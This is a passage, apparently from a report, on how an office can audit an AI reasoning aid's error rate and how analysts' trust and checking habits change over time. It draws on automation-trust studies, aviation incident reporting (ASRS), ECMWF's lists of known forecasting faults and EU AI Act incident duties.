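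A manager reading this log would conclude that rule changes are hardly a problem. The log may also count right answers as errors. If the analysts reject 4 right answers as well as the wrong ones they catch, the log shows 10 overrides and a rate of 2%, so somebody should recheck every override before counting it.

In a random audit, the office picks answers at random and checks each one, whether or not anyone doubted it. Suppose it audits 100 of the week's answers and finds 6 errors. The estimated error rate is 6%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 13%. Dividing the log's rate of 1.2% by the audit's 6% gives a noticing rate of 20%. Given the audit's interval, the noticing rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 54%.

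That estimate is rough, but ten such weeks would make it much more precise. With 60 errors in 1,000 audited answers, the interval for the error rate narrows to between 4.6% and 7.7%. If the logged rate is still 1.2%, the noticing rate is between 16% and 26%. At ten minutes an answer, the audits take about 17 hours a week.

Counting how many of the 6 audited errors were already in the log gives only a very rough estimate of the noticing rate, because there are so few errors. If one was in the log, the rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 64%.

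An audit can also cover some questions more heavily than others. If half of the 100 audited answers concern rule changes, the office will very likely notice the aid's trouble with them, but it then has to weight the two groups by their share of all questions to get the overall rate. The office can give extra coverage only to categories that somebody has thought of. An audit this small will also usually miss failures as rare as the confusion between the two agencies.

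### What an auditor can check in a reasoning aid's answer

These calculations treat an answer as right or wrong and assume that the auditor can tell which. She can find out within minutes whether some parts of an AI reasoning aid's answer are right, but she may never find out about others.

| Part of the answer | How to check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Look up the source | Whether a better source exists |
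| Quotation | Search the source for the words | Whether the passage means the same in context |
| Calculation | Redo it | Whether it was the right thing to calculate |
| Forecast | Wait, and score many together | Whether any single forecast was reasonable |
| Weighing of evidence | Compare with independent judgments | Who is right when they differ |
| Omission | Research the question afresh | What the second researcher also missed |

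It takes many forecasts to judge a decision aid, even though forecasts seem the easiest output to check because events eventually settle them. If the aid gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been a good one. When a well-calibrated aid gives each of 50 events a 70% chance, about 35 should happen, and anything from 29 to 41 would be unsurprising. If the aid is overconfident and such events happen only 60% of the time, about 30 of the 50 will happen. That is within the range, so 50 forecasts are often too few to reveal the overconfidence.

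Omissions are harder to find because they leave no trace in the answer. An answer can cite real cases, quote them accurately and still leave out the one that decides the question. Suppose 2 of the 6 wrong answers in the office's audit are wrong for this reason, and the auditor checks only citations, quotations and figures. She finds 4 errors and reports an error rate of 4%. The noticing rate is then calculated as 30% instead of 20%, which makes the analysts look more watchful than they are, because the auditor missed the same kind of error they did.

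To find omissions, the auditor has to answer some questions herself before reading the aid's answers. If each question takes two hours, doing this for 10 of the 100 audited answers would take 20 hours, compared with 15 hours for the quick checks on the other 90.

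## How users' reliance changes over weeks and months

A manager can learn from an audit how often the aid is wrong, but most analysts judge it by the answers they read and the errors they happen to catch. Their checking habits change as these experiences build up. Laboratory experiments show how a single failure affects people over the next few hours. A few studies, mostly of drivers, follow the same people for weeks or months.

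### What one failure does

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 88 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis, and if the student confirmed it, the aid carried out the repair. Students could check most diagnoses by clicking on two to four gauges, each of which then showed its reading for ten seconds. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier account of the same experiment, reports that the students had first learned to diagnose faults by hand and passed a test. The researchers also told them that the aid was not perfect and that they should check every diagnosis.

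The aid gave half of the students a wrong first diagnosis. It then gave every student either 5 correct diagnoses in half an hour or 20 in two hours, followed by a wrong one.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| All | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

Seeing the aid fail once early on cut the share of students who followed its final wrong diagnosis from about 20% to under 5%. The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference, although Manzey and colleagues had expected a longer run of them to make students more careless. Only 11 students followed the wrong diagnosis, so the exact shares are uncertain. But in the two-hour groups, students who had seen the early failure also checked more, opening 97.4% of the gauges they needed, compared with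 92.0% for the others.

Students also rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block. The ratings fell sharply after the early failure and were still low five correct diagnoses later. Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one. The students kept checking almost everything even as their trust returned, so a survey at that point would have shown nearly normal trust but not the lasting change in behaviour.

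Opening a gauge also does not ensure that a person reads it correctly. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened all the gauges they needed. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the gauges had shown, 4 of those 5 could not say correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the wrong diagnosis, but the flow was much lower. In a companion experiment with 56 students, 11 of the 18 who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every gauge they needed. An office that logged how often analysts open the aid's cited sources would count visits like these as checks.

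The extra vigilance did not last in a study of drivers. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 people in a simulator of an automated car. They could watch YouTube videos but had to take over when necessary. In one 15-minute drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. The drivers' trust, which they rated from 1 to 7, fell by about a third, but it was already rising ten seconds after the second swerve and recovered fully during the drive. Drivers watched the road more when the car swerved but soon went back to their videos, and by the end they were watching the road about as much as at the start. The study tracked this recovery only in the 20 drivers whose swerves came early.

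Both groups regained their trust, but only the students stayed more careful. This is probably partly because the students could check a diagnosis with a few clicks and were told to, while the drivers had to stop watching a video to check. It may also be because a driver can see a swerve when it happens, so she may feel safe waiting for the next one. A wrong diagnosis looks like a right one until somebody opens the gauges, and a wrong answer from an AI reasoning aid is much more like a wrong diagnosis than a swerve.

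Drivers did adjust to risks they could see. On two earlier drives, their average trust was 5.7 in sunny weather and 3.8 in heavy rain with poor visibility, slight swerves and half their pay apparently at stake. They took over manually 1.3 times on the sunny drive and 3.3 times on the rainy one, and the share of time they spent looking at the videos fell from 42% to 27%. Every driver did the sunny drive first, so the order might account for part of the difference, although Ebinger and colleagues argue that practice would have raised trust.

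In the office, each analyst meets about 1.5 wrong answers a week and notices one in five, so she notices one error in about 83 questions. If 20 right answers restored her trust, as in the spacecraft experiment, her trust would recover within a week and hold for more than two weeks, until she noticed another error. If she noticed every error, she would see one in about 17 questions, and her trust would seldom recover fully before the next. The figure of 20 comes from a simulator and will not be exact for an analyst. But her trust can respond only to the errors she notices, so an aid that was wrong 1.2% of the time, always obviously, would affect it the same way.

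### Early failures and late failures

Lee and See's feedback loop and the hot stove effect both suggest that how well a decision tool happens to perform in an analyst's first week could have a lasting effect on how much she relies on it.

The evidence is mixed on whether early failures damage trust more than late ones. Ebinger and colleagues expected that they would, because drivers would not yet understand the system. But trust fell 31% after early swerves and 35% after late ones, a difference that could easily be chance. In an experiment by Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), 208 people judged 14 legal cases before and after seeing an algorithm's advice, and their trust fell significantly after both early and late errors.

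These experiments each lasted a single sitting. *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) followed 201 people over three sessions in a week. In each session, people searched a housing website twice for the one home out of 12 that met a client's requirements, and could ask an intelligent system for a suggestion. The researchers divided the participants into eight groups, one for each possible order of sessions with right or wrong advice. After each session, people filled in a 12-item trust questionnaire.

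When only one session had correct advice, people trusted the system more on average if that session came first rather than last. When two sessions had correct advice, the order made no significant difference. People who got wrong advice in the first session and correct advice in the next two gained trust after each of the later sessions.

The reported figures on behaviour show a similar pattern. In groups that received wrong suggestions in the second session after a good first session, 30% to 44% of the people who looked at a wrong suggestion submitted it as their answer. Among people whose first session had also been bad, 0% to 20% did. By the third session, the share was 6% to 21% in every group that received wrong advice, including the group that had seen only right advice before. Each share comes from a couple of dozen people at most, but a good start seems to have made people too willing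 to accept suggestions for a few days, after which the effect faded.

With experience, people in this experiment also learned to rely more on a good system and less on a bad one. Among those who always received right suggestions, the share who submitted one after looking at it rose from 35% in the first search to 89% in the last. Among those who received only wrong suggestions, the share who asked for one fell from 54% to 29%.

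They had an advantage that the office's analysts lack, because they could check a suggested home against a list of three or five requirements and see at once whether the system was wrong. The system was also wrong in both searches of a bad session and right in both searches of a good one, whereas the office's aid mixes 30 wrong answers into 500. Someone who catches a wrong answer from the aid learns little about its next answer unless she knows what the two questions have in common.

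*The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), a doctoral thesis at Eindhoven University of Technology, combines four experiments, including one with four sessions over two weeks, with interviews in a logistics company. It concludes that some first experiences can anchor people's behaviour and lead to temporary overreliance or underreliance. It also reports that people became more tolerant of errors as they grew familiar with a system, and that this tolerance may not always be appropriate. Both results fit the housing experiment, in which people could still see the system's mistakes, if people stop correcting their habits once a system feels familiar.

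### Trust settles quickly, and unseen limits fade

Two studies of adaptive cruise control show what happens to reliance over longer periods. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it down to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Its sensors may miss a motorcycle, for example, or lose track of the car in front on a bend, and the driver then has to step in.

In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) had 15 people who had never used adaptive cruise control (ACC) read the owner's manual, then drive the same route with the system ten times within two months. Learning, trust and acceptance followed the power law of learning, under which each doubling of practice produces the same proportional improvement, so going from one drive to two helps about as much as going from four to eight. Little changed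 after the fifth drive, or 3.5 hours and 185 kilometres.

Limits that the drivers had read about but never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models of the system. Beggiato and colleagues recommend reminding users of these limits from time to time. Their drivers took the same road every time, so they may have learned how the system behaves on that road more than how it behaves in general. An analyst who mostly asks about one area of law could likewise form a habit that fits that area and apply it to other questions.

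*Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same road study, also reports an experiment with 51 drivers. Each drove 56 kilometres of motorway in a simulator three times within six weeks. All the drivers used the same system, but one group read a correct description of it, one read a flattering description that left out its problems, and one read about problems that never occurred.

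After using the system, all three groups held similar beliefs about it, close to those of the correctly informed group, but their trust still differed. Trust grew steadily among the correctly informed drivers. It also grew, from a lower starting point, among the drivers given exaggerated warnings. Among drivers who had read the flattering description, trust fell throughout and did not recover. In this experiment, failures did no lasting damage to trust if drivers knew about them in advance.

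The researchers also measured how often drivers completed a visual task while driving. Correctly informed drivers put the task aside when a risky situation came up. Drivers given the flattering description did so only after they had encountered a problem. Drivers who had read about problems that never occurred had become less alert to them by the second drive.

Forgetting those warnings was reasonable, since the problems did not exist. But a driver who has not met a problem cannot tell whether the warning was false or the situation just hasn't come up yet. An analyst faces the same uncertainty if a memo warns that the aid confuses two agencies once in 1,000 answers. If she asks 250 questions in ten weeks, she has a 78% chance of not encountering that error.

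Ten weeks without noticing the confusion give her almost no reason to drop the memo's warning. Suppose she starts with a 50% belief that the memo is right. If it is right, she has a 78% chance of seeing no confusion in ten weeks, and if it is wrong, a 100% chance. By Bayes' rule, her belief should fall to 0.78 / (0.78 + 1), or about 44%, assuming she would recognize the confusion every time. If she would recognize it only one time in five, her belief should fall to about 49%. The driving studies suggest that she may forget the warning anyway.

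Trust that settles after a few hours or weeks therefore says little about rare failures, which a single analyst may not meet for years.

### Confidence without knowledge

Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, studied people learning to use adaptive cruise control in their own cars. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, supported the study. Participants had bought their first car with the system within the previous six weeks, and 37 of them took the same test six times over 24 weeks. The test had 20 true-or-false statements and three traffic situations in which drivers had to predict what the car would do. Eight questions covered what the system does, and 15 covered its limits. Drivers also rated their confidence on a four-step scale for each statement.

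| Week | All questions right | What the system does | Its limits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.6% | 89.5% | 57.5% | 70.6% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 90.2% | 64.5% | 79.4% |
| 24 | 74.9% | 87.8% | 65.9% | 84.1% |

Drivers' confidence rose by more than 13 points, clearly more than chance would produce. Their understanding rose by about six points, which could have been chance (p = 0.08). Drivers knew from the start what the system does, so nearly all of the improvement in understanding came from questions about its limits, mostly in the first month. Confidence kept rising after that, but at six months drivers still got about a third of the questions about limits wrong.

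The averages don't show the large differences between people. Carney and colleagues sorted the drivers into four groups by their final understanding and confidence. Each group's first-week score is its final score minus its reported gain.

| Group at week 24 | Drivers | Understanding, week 1 to 24 | Confidence, week 1 to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and confident | 10 | 75.3% to 90.5% | 74.4% to 93.6% |
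| Strong and unsure | 8 | 62.5% to 87.5% | 72.2% to 75.0% |
| Weak and confident | 12 | 70.6% to 67.0% | 71.3% to 89.8% |
| Weak and unsure | 7 | 62.8% to 51.6% | 62.2% to 71.1% |

The 12 drivers in the weak and confident group are the worrying ones. They began with about average knowledge and confidence. Six months later they knew no more, but they were about as confident as the best-informed drivers. The strong and unsure group learned the most but gained hardly any confidence. Carney and colleagues report that an earlier six-month study also found a group with poor understanding and high confidence.

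The table probably exaggerates the contrast. The researchers formed the groups from the final scores, so a driver who guessed well on the last test was more likely to end up in a strong group and to appear to have improved. Someone whose knowledge stays the same can easily score ten points higher or lower from one 23-question test to the next. So the falls in the two weak groups don't show that owning the car made anyone's understanding worse. The rise in confidence is harder to explain this way, because it was large on average and appeared to some degree in all four groups.

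At the end of the study, 27 of the drivers used a simulator in which the cruise control failed to respond to a slow motorcycle, a work zone and a car that had drifted towards the shoulder. Their test scores did not predict how quickly they braked or steered, which Carney and colleagues attribute mainly to the small sample. When they added drivers from an earlier study, which had trained some people thoroughly and others hardly at all, drivers with higher scores tended to react faster in all three situations. No one tested the owners' driving in the first week, so the study cannot show whether six months of use made them react faster.

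It also can't show why some drivers learned and others didn't. One plausible explanation is that some drivers met more of the system's limits. Carney and colleagues cite a study that combined driving data from 132 people with interviews of 12 of them. It found that people built a better mental model when they met situations that challenged their understanding. A driver who uses cruise control only on an empty motorway meets few such situations, so she can grow more confident over many hours of practice without learning more about the system's limits.

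### Years with the same system

Few studies follow people who have used a decision tool for years. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) reports interviews with logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some of them since its introduction. They clearly pointed out its flaws but had come to trust it anyway. They resemble the drivers who kept trusting a system whose problems they already knew about.

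Inconsistent behaviour and frequent efforts to improve the system disrupted this trust. The experts found it harder to understand and control the system when it kept changing. The office's analysts could have to relearn the system with each new version, perhaps before they have learned the limits of the last one.

The expert planners also overrode decisions they knew to be correct, to protect their colleagues' well-being, since an efficient plan can still be hard on the people who carry it out. This was underreliance, but the planners seem to have had a good reason that the system did not take into account. An override log would need to record that reason.

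Interviews show how people remember and explain their trust, so they cannot establish whether the expert planners' trust was justified. They also leave out anyone who had given up on the system or left the job. Still, the planners had spent years seeing what happened to the plans they approved, which participants in short experiments cannot do.

### From cars and control rooms to advice

People learned most from experience in the studies where they could see the failure. Being able to see failures matters more than how many hours people use a tool. When a car doesn't slow down for a motorcycle, the driver knows at once, and someone looking for a home can check each requirement. But an analyst may use an outdated threshold for months without any sign that it is wrong.

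Suppose an analyst uses the aid for 24 weeks, as long as the car owners used their cruise control, and asks it 600 questions. The aid's true error rate is 6%, so she gets about 36 wrong answers, of which she notices 7. If she treats every other answer as right, she will estimate an error rate of 1.2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 2.4%. After her first week, with 25 questions and no error noticed, she could rule out only rates above about 11%, so 6% was still possible. After 24 weeks, she is more certain of the error rate but has ruled out the true one.

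This can cost the office money. With the 80-cent penalty for a wrong answer, an analyst who believes the aid is wrong 1.2% of the time accepts every answer, because that rate is well below the break-even point. If all 20 analysts do this, the office loses $5.20 a week, whereas it would lose nothing if they checked every answer.

People also check less when checking takes more effort. In the companion experiment with 56 students, those with an aid opened more than 90% of the gauges they needed on average. They checked less on the most complicated faults, where they also had to change the system's settings and watch what happened. Checking fell most among students whose aid did the most work for them. Checking an answer in the office takes about ten minutes, so people there probably won't match the near-perfect checking that followed one early failure in the spacecraft simulator. Manzey and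 colleagues caution that effects that usually develop over months or years may look different in an experiment of a few hours.

Two studies of advice seem to conflict. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, report that managers react more strongly to errors in an AI system's forecasts than to errors in those of a traditional model with identical performance, and make larger adjustments when the AI system performs poorly. In a doctoral thesis from Munich, Zhang found that people were especially prone to overrely on AI recommendations when decisions were hard and after repeated interactions. Explaining which features had led to a recommendation did not solve the problem.

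An analyst can come to rely on a decision aid less for some answers and more for others. If the filing website rejects a form number the aid gave her, she may check every form number from then on. Meanwhile, she may accept more and more of its answers about thresholds, because those are hard to judge and nothing ever seems to go wrong. She would then be checking most for errors that an outside check, such as the website's, would have caught anyway.

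The durations in the driving studies probably do not apply to AI reasoning aids. Adaptive cruise control does one job, and its manual lists many of its limits. An AI reasoning aid answers questions on any subject, so an analyst may need separate experience with tax, pensions and each new kind of question. Carney and colleagues note that even adaptive cruise control varies considerably between cars, and that it is unclear how well knowledge of one system transfers to another. There is therefore little reason to expect an analyst's reliance to be well calibrated after 3.5 hours, or even after 24 weeks.

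The general pattern seems more likely to carry over to language models. Trust settles early, people forget known limits they don't encounter, and they can become more confident without learning more about the tool. These changes depend on what people see rather than on the tool being a car. This is an inference, since none of the studies followed people who used a language model for months.

The office could track how analysts' beliefs about the aid change with a version of Carney and colleagues' questionnaire. It would write 20 statements about the aid, such as "it usually says when a rule has changed in the past year". Each analyst would judge whether each statement is true and rate her confidence, once in her first week and again after six months. The office would check the answers against random audits. The test is too short to rank individual analysts reliably, but it could show which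 statements many of them get wrong with high confidence. If 15 of 20 analysts are sure that the aid warns them about recent changes, and the audits show that it seldom does, the manager would know to correct that belief first.

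## Recording failures and passing the lessons on

A manager who corrects 15 analysts' beliefs about the aid this month will have to do it again when new people join. She can only correct beliefs that somebody has found to be wrong, and nobody will notice a pattern if several analysts have each seen only one case. Written records can bring those cases together if people file them and somebody reads them.

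### What a failure record contains

A failure record is a written description of one observed failure, the conditions in which it occurred and what people did about it. For example, an analyst might file one after noticing that the decision tool gave an outdated threshold.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and tool version | 4 March, version 3.1 |
| Question type | Threshold in a rule that changed in January |
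| What was wrong | The aid gave the old threshold of 50,000 instead of 40,000 |
| Source of the right answer | Current official text |
| How the analyst noticed | She opened the official text to copy a paragraph number |
| Consequence | None, because the client's figure was 30,000 |
| Workaround | Paste the current text of the rule into the question |
| Status | Nobody has tested the workaround yet |

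The question type is probably the most useful field, and it should describe the question rather than the mistake. A colleague can tell whether "a rule that changed recently" fits her question as soon as she reads it, but "the aid made up a figure" helps her only after she has found the mistake.

The office can learn which checks work by looking at how analysts noticed their errors. This analyst noticed the error by accident, so a similar one could easily be missed.

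Dillon and Tinsley found that people judge a near miss about as favourably as a success, so she may feel that a harmless error isn't worth recording. But the same answer would have misled a client with a figure of 45,000. The version number matters when the vendor changes the model, because without it nobody can tell which records still apply.

Records of a rare failure accumulate slowly. The aid gives 30 wrong answers a week, and the analysts notice 6 of them. If they record half of those, the office gets 3 records a week. The confusion between the two agencies makes one answer in 1,000 wrong, so at these rates the office would record it once in every 10,000 answers, or once every 20 weeks on average. The office would need 60 weeks for a 95% chance of at least one such record, and 126 weeks for a 95% chance of at least three.

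An organization can save more than a year by investigating after a single record. An analyst would ask the aid 30 questions about the agencies and spend about five hours checking the answers. Doing this for every record would take 15 hours a week, so someone has to pick out the failures that would be serious if they recurred.

### Free text, categories and names

Fixed categories make records easy to count, but analysts may not agree on which one to use. If the form offers "wrong figure", "wrong source", "outdated rule" and "other", the agency confusion could plausibly fit several of them. If three analysts each picked one of the four at random, the chance of all three matching would be one in 16. A free-text search for the agencies' abbreviation would find all three records.

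The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for US aviation, combines the two approaches. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, people in aviation send in reports, and experienced analysts code them with a standard classification. A small group that codes reports every day will probably be more consistent than thousands of pilots who file one each. The office could copy this by letting analysts describe an error in their own words and having one person assign the category.

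It should also keep the number of categories small. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, sorts its rainfall forecasts into types and corrects each type differently. According to ECMWF's *Blog from May, 2026* (2026), the latest version has about 1,400 types, each with at least about 2,000 past cases. The office will have 150 records a year. Five question types and four kinds of error would already divide those into 20 combinations with 7 or 8 records each on average, and numbers that small can double from one year to the next by chance.

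ASRS reports are confidential but not anonymous. While NASA's analysts work on a report, they know who sent it and can phone that person to clarify a point, which an anonymous form would not allow. They then remove all identifying details, return the part of the form that bears the name as proof of filing, and destroy the original. After that, nobody can ask the reporter anything more, even if a similar case turns up years later.

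In an office of 20, removing the name from a report does little to hide who wrote it, because everyone knows who works on pensions. The manager can do more by promising not to punish people for what they report. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes a limited promise of this kind. A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within 10 days avoids a fine or suspension if the violation was not deliberate, involved no crime or accident, and was her first in five years. The FAA may still find that she broke the rule. The manager could promise that a mistake reported within 10 days will not count against an analyst unless she knew the answer was wrong when she used it.

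### Confidential reporting in aviation

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of a crash that a shared warning might have prevented. In October 1974 United Airlines had an incident that foreshadowed the crash, but it shared what it learned only within the company. That December, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board (Hooey, 2021, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*). According to AVweb's *ASRS*, airlines had no way to share such information with one another, so TWA never knew of the fault. NASA and the FAA set up the reporting system in 1976.

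Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, dispatchers and cabin crew can report incidents, hazards, close calls and examples of good practice to NASA. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and reports of the same event go into a single record. The analysts choose some reports for full analysis and add them to a public database. If a report describes a hazard, they alert an organization that can deal with it, because NASA has no power to do so itself. In 2023, after an alert about its markings, Los Angeles airport decided to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge so that pilots would not mistake the area for an active one.

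NASA received about 400 reports a month in the programme's first years and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received more than two million and sent 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Most reports lead to no alert, but researchers can still learn by studying many of them together. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes a study in which Jones and Endsley analysed 143 ASRS incidents from 1986 to 1992 to find out why people had lost track of their situation. The biggest problem was that people failed to monitor, most often because another task distracted them.

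Jones and Endsley could find this only because people had described their own behaviour as well as the equipment. An office form with a field for what the analyst was doing at the time might reveal similar patterns, such as errors that go unnoticed when several memos are due the same afternoon.

Voluntary reports can show that a problem exists but not how common it is, because the number of reports does not show what share of incidents people report. The number fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. It is also 22 times what it was in the 1970s, but that does not mean flying has become 22 times as dangerous. The protection from penalties may also skew the reports, because a pilot who has broken a rule has more to gain from filing one than a pilot who has only seen a hazard.

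The office can estimate underreporting more easily. At the end of a week, the manager could ask everyone which wrong answers they noticed. If they remember six and three are on file, they are recording about half of what they notice. If they notice only 20% of wrong answers, the records cover about one in ten.

Some failures lead to almost no reports, even when people are willing to file them. A hospital that relied on staff reports about the first version of Epic's sepsis model would hear a lot about its false alerts and very little about the patients it missed. The hospital might then set the model to alert less often, and the model would miss even more patients.

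### ECMWF's lists of known faults

ECMWF publishes a list of known faults for each of its main forecasting models. Two of these models use AI trained on past weather data instead of simulating the physics of the atmosphere. The entries below come from *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* and, for the Andes, from *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues*.

| Fault | Conditions | What ECMWF has done |
|---|---|---|
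| Rain that does not fall, usually 1 to 2 mm a day | The same few places each time, even under clear skies | Fixed it in July 2025 |
| Larger errors in solar radiation than elsewhere | Around the Horn of Africa | Is investigating |
| Winds too weak | The strongest winds around cyclones | Listed the fault |
| Unrealistic temperatures beneath high ground such as the Andes | Forecasts for more than about ten days ahead | Is investigating |

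Each of these entries describes the conditions in which a problem occurs, so a forecaster can use it before she knows whether a forecast is right. ECMWF also notes where a model does well. For example, the first AI model often forecasts temperatures near the ground much more accurately than the physics-based model, even in situations where the AI model's training data were inconsistent. Such notes should help readers avoid relying too little on a model, which a list of failures alone could encourage.

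ECMWF also admits when it lacks ground truth. In tests from February 2025, showers and thunderstorms accounted for 47% of the rain in the AI model's forecasts and 56% in the physics-based model's. ECMWF said of the difference that "it is hard to verify what is the truth." The office could write a similar entry when two of its analysts disagree about whether an answer was wrong.

An organization that builds its own tool can use its record of failures to fix the tool, as ECMWF did with the false rain. ECMWF traced the fault to too much emphasis on soil moisture in training. It trained a new version that gave soil moisture a hundredth of the weight, and the false rain disappeared while the forecasts stayed about as good. The office cannot retrain its aid, so it would have to persuade the vendor to do so.

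One user's complaint can also uncover a general fault. In 2025 a national user reported that ECMWF had forecast too much rain. ECMWF's staff examined this and other cases, ran systematic tests, and found that forecasts tend to be much too wet when the air near the ground is dry, and too dry when that air is close to saturation. In May 2026 ECMWF began taking near-ground humidity into account in its rainfall corrections.

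Other faults last much longer. An old copy of ECMWF's list for its physics-based model, apparently from late 2015, had 25 entries. One was that showers forming over the sea did not move inland as they should in the model, which could make inland rainfall forecasts several millimetres too low. Forecasters near coasts had to allow for this fault themselves for more than ten years, until the model version of May 2026, with which ECMWF reported better inland movement of such rain.

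People do not always read the lists. ECMWF's *Forecast User Portal* links to them prominently, and users can report new problems through a support site. ECMWF tells forecasters in its *Forecaster User Guide* not to simply follow the models, and it relies on their feedback to identify shortcomings. Yet Hewson (2022) noted in slides on a user survey that some respondents had raised problems ECMWF had already documented. People who answer such surveys are probably more engaged than average, so other users may know even less about the lists.

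A vendor would find it harder to compile a similar list for an AI reasoning aid. ECMWF can compare a forecast with the actual weather within days, but there is no comparable way to check whether a memo weighed the evidence well. ECMWF also works for its member states, which benefit from knowing the faults, while a commercial vendor may worry that a public list would drive customers away.

### Sharing between organizations, and the law

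If ten offices like this one pooled their records, they would have a 95% chance of recording the agency confusion at least once within 6 weeks instead of 60. But competing firms may not want to tell each other about their mistakes, and their records may contain clients' details. According to AVweb, aviation needed a neutral third party for this reason. The FAA pays for ASRS and grants the protection from penalties, but NASA runs the system largely outside the FAA's influence. A trade association could perhaps run a similar system for users of an AI reasoning aid.

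Publishing a failure does not ensure that other organizations act on it. Some kept using Epic's first sepsis model after a published study reported its failures, though they may have had good reasons, such as the cost of switching.

The law requires some sharing. An amendment to the European Union's AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postpones most duties for high-risk systems because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as certain biometric systems, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU product law.

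The postponement does not cover the duties to monitor a high-risk system after release and to report serious incidents. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists these as in force since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk were postponed, so it is unclear how many companies have to report anything before December 2027. A type of system that was on the market before the relevant date also stays exempt until its provider significantly changes the design.

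| Duty | Who has it | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Provider of a high-risk system | Reports go to a national authority, or to the EU's AI Office if the provider's group built both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, with some exceptions |
| Monitor the system after release | Provider of a high-risk system | The European Commission must publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027 |
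| Pass on known limitations and failure modes | Original provider, when another company becomes the provider, for example by turning the system into a high-risk one | The duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one |

When the AI Office receives a report, it must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the provider's country. *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes draft guidance from September 2025 meant to help companies comply. Under the original Act, the Commission could have imposed a single template for monitoring plans, but the template will now be voluntary. This gives companies flexibility but may make their records harder to combine.

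Hardly any of this applies to the office's 30 wrong answers a week. An aid that answers questions about regulations is probably not a high-risk system, and an outdated threshold in a memo is very unlikely to count as a serious incident. The office's vendor could also avoid the duty to pass on failure modes by putting a clear restriction in its terms. So the office will have to arrange any exchange of records about small, frequent failures itself or with other offices.

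### Turning records into rules and habits

At 150 records a year, the office would have 900 after six years. NASA's lessons database had about that many entries in 2002, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for the US Congress, examined it. One NASA manager told the auditors that searching them took more than two weeks, according to Government Executive's *NASA managers not sharing lessons learned, report says* (2002). ECMWF's list for its first AI model has ten entries. The office could keep its individual records for reference, but it should merge them into a short list with one entry for each failure mode.

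Not every entry needs a rule. Each week the analysts ask the aid roughly five questions involving the two easily confused agencies, and it gets a tenth of them wrong. At that error rate, an analyst should accept the answers if the penalty for a wrong one is 16 cents and check them if it is 80 cents. Checking all five would take 50 minutes a week and prevent one wrong answer every two weeks.

A workaround may take less work than a check. If an analyst suggests writing out each agency's full name in the question, the office can test this by asking 30 questions with the full names. If the workaround made no difference, the chance of getting 30 right answers in a row would be only about 4%. Getting all 30 right would therefore be good evidence that it helps, although the error rate could still be several per cent.

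Somebody has to be responsible for the list, read new records, run such tests and delete entries that no longer apply. Colleagues also start asking this person about the aid, so the office needs a second person who can take over when the first is away or leaves.

The analysts could also discuss recent failures in a debrief, a meeting about what happened in recent work and what to do differently. A weekly 20-minute debrief for all 20 analysts would take 6 hours and 40 minutes of working time, enough to check 40 answers. If the office spent that time checking answers about recent rule changes, it would find about 10 errors, so the debrief would have to be very productive to justify the time.

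ECMWF divides the work between a daily report, weekly weather discussions and a quarterly evaluation and development meeting (Prates, 2021). The office could follow a similar pattern. The owner would read the records every week and discuss unclear ones with the analysts concerned, and everyone would meet once a month. Monthly meetings would take about a quarter of the time of weekly ones and could still reach people who never open the list.

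These meetings should also cover correct answers that somebody rejected. The GAO found few positive lessons in NASA's database. If the office discusses only failures, analysts will hear only about the 6% of answers that are wrong, and some may start to check too much.

People also pass on lessons in conversation. NASA managers told the GAO that they shared lessons in project reviews, informal discussions and training, but that they were unfamiliar with lessons from other centres and programmes. Lessons spread quickly this way, but mostly among people who already work together.

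Talk can also spread untested complaints, such as the one Wildeman's caseworkers shared, that their algorithm gave too much weight to the past. The owner of the office's list could enter a common complaint as "suspected" and then test it. If several analysts say the aid is bad at pension rules, she can ask it 30 questions about pension rules that have not changed recently.

### How organizations forget

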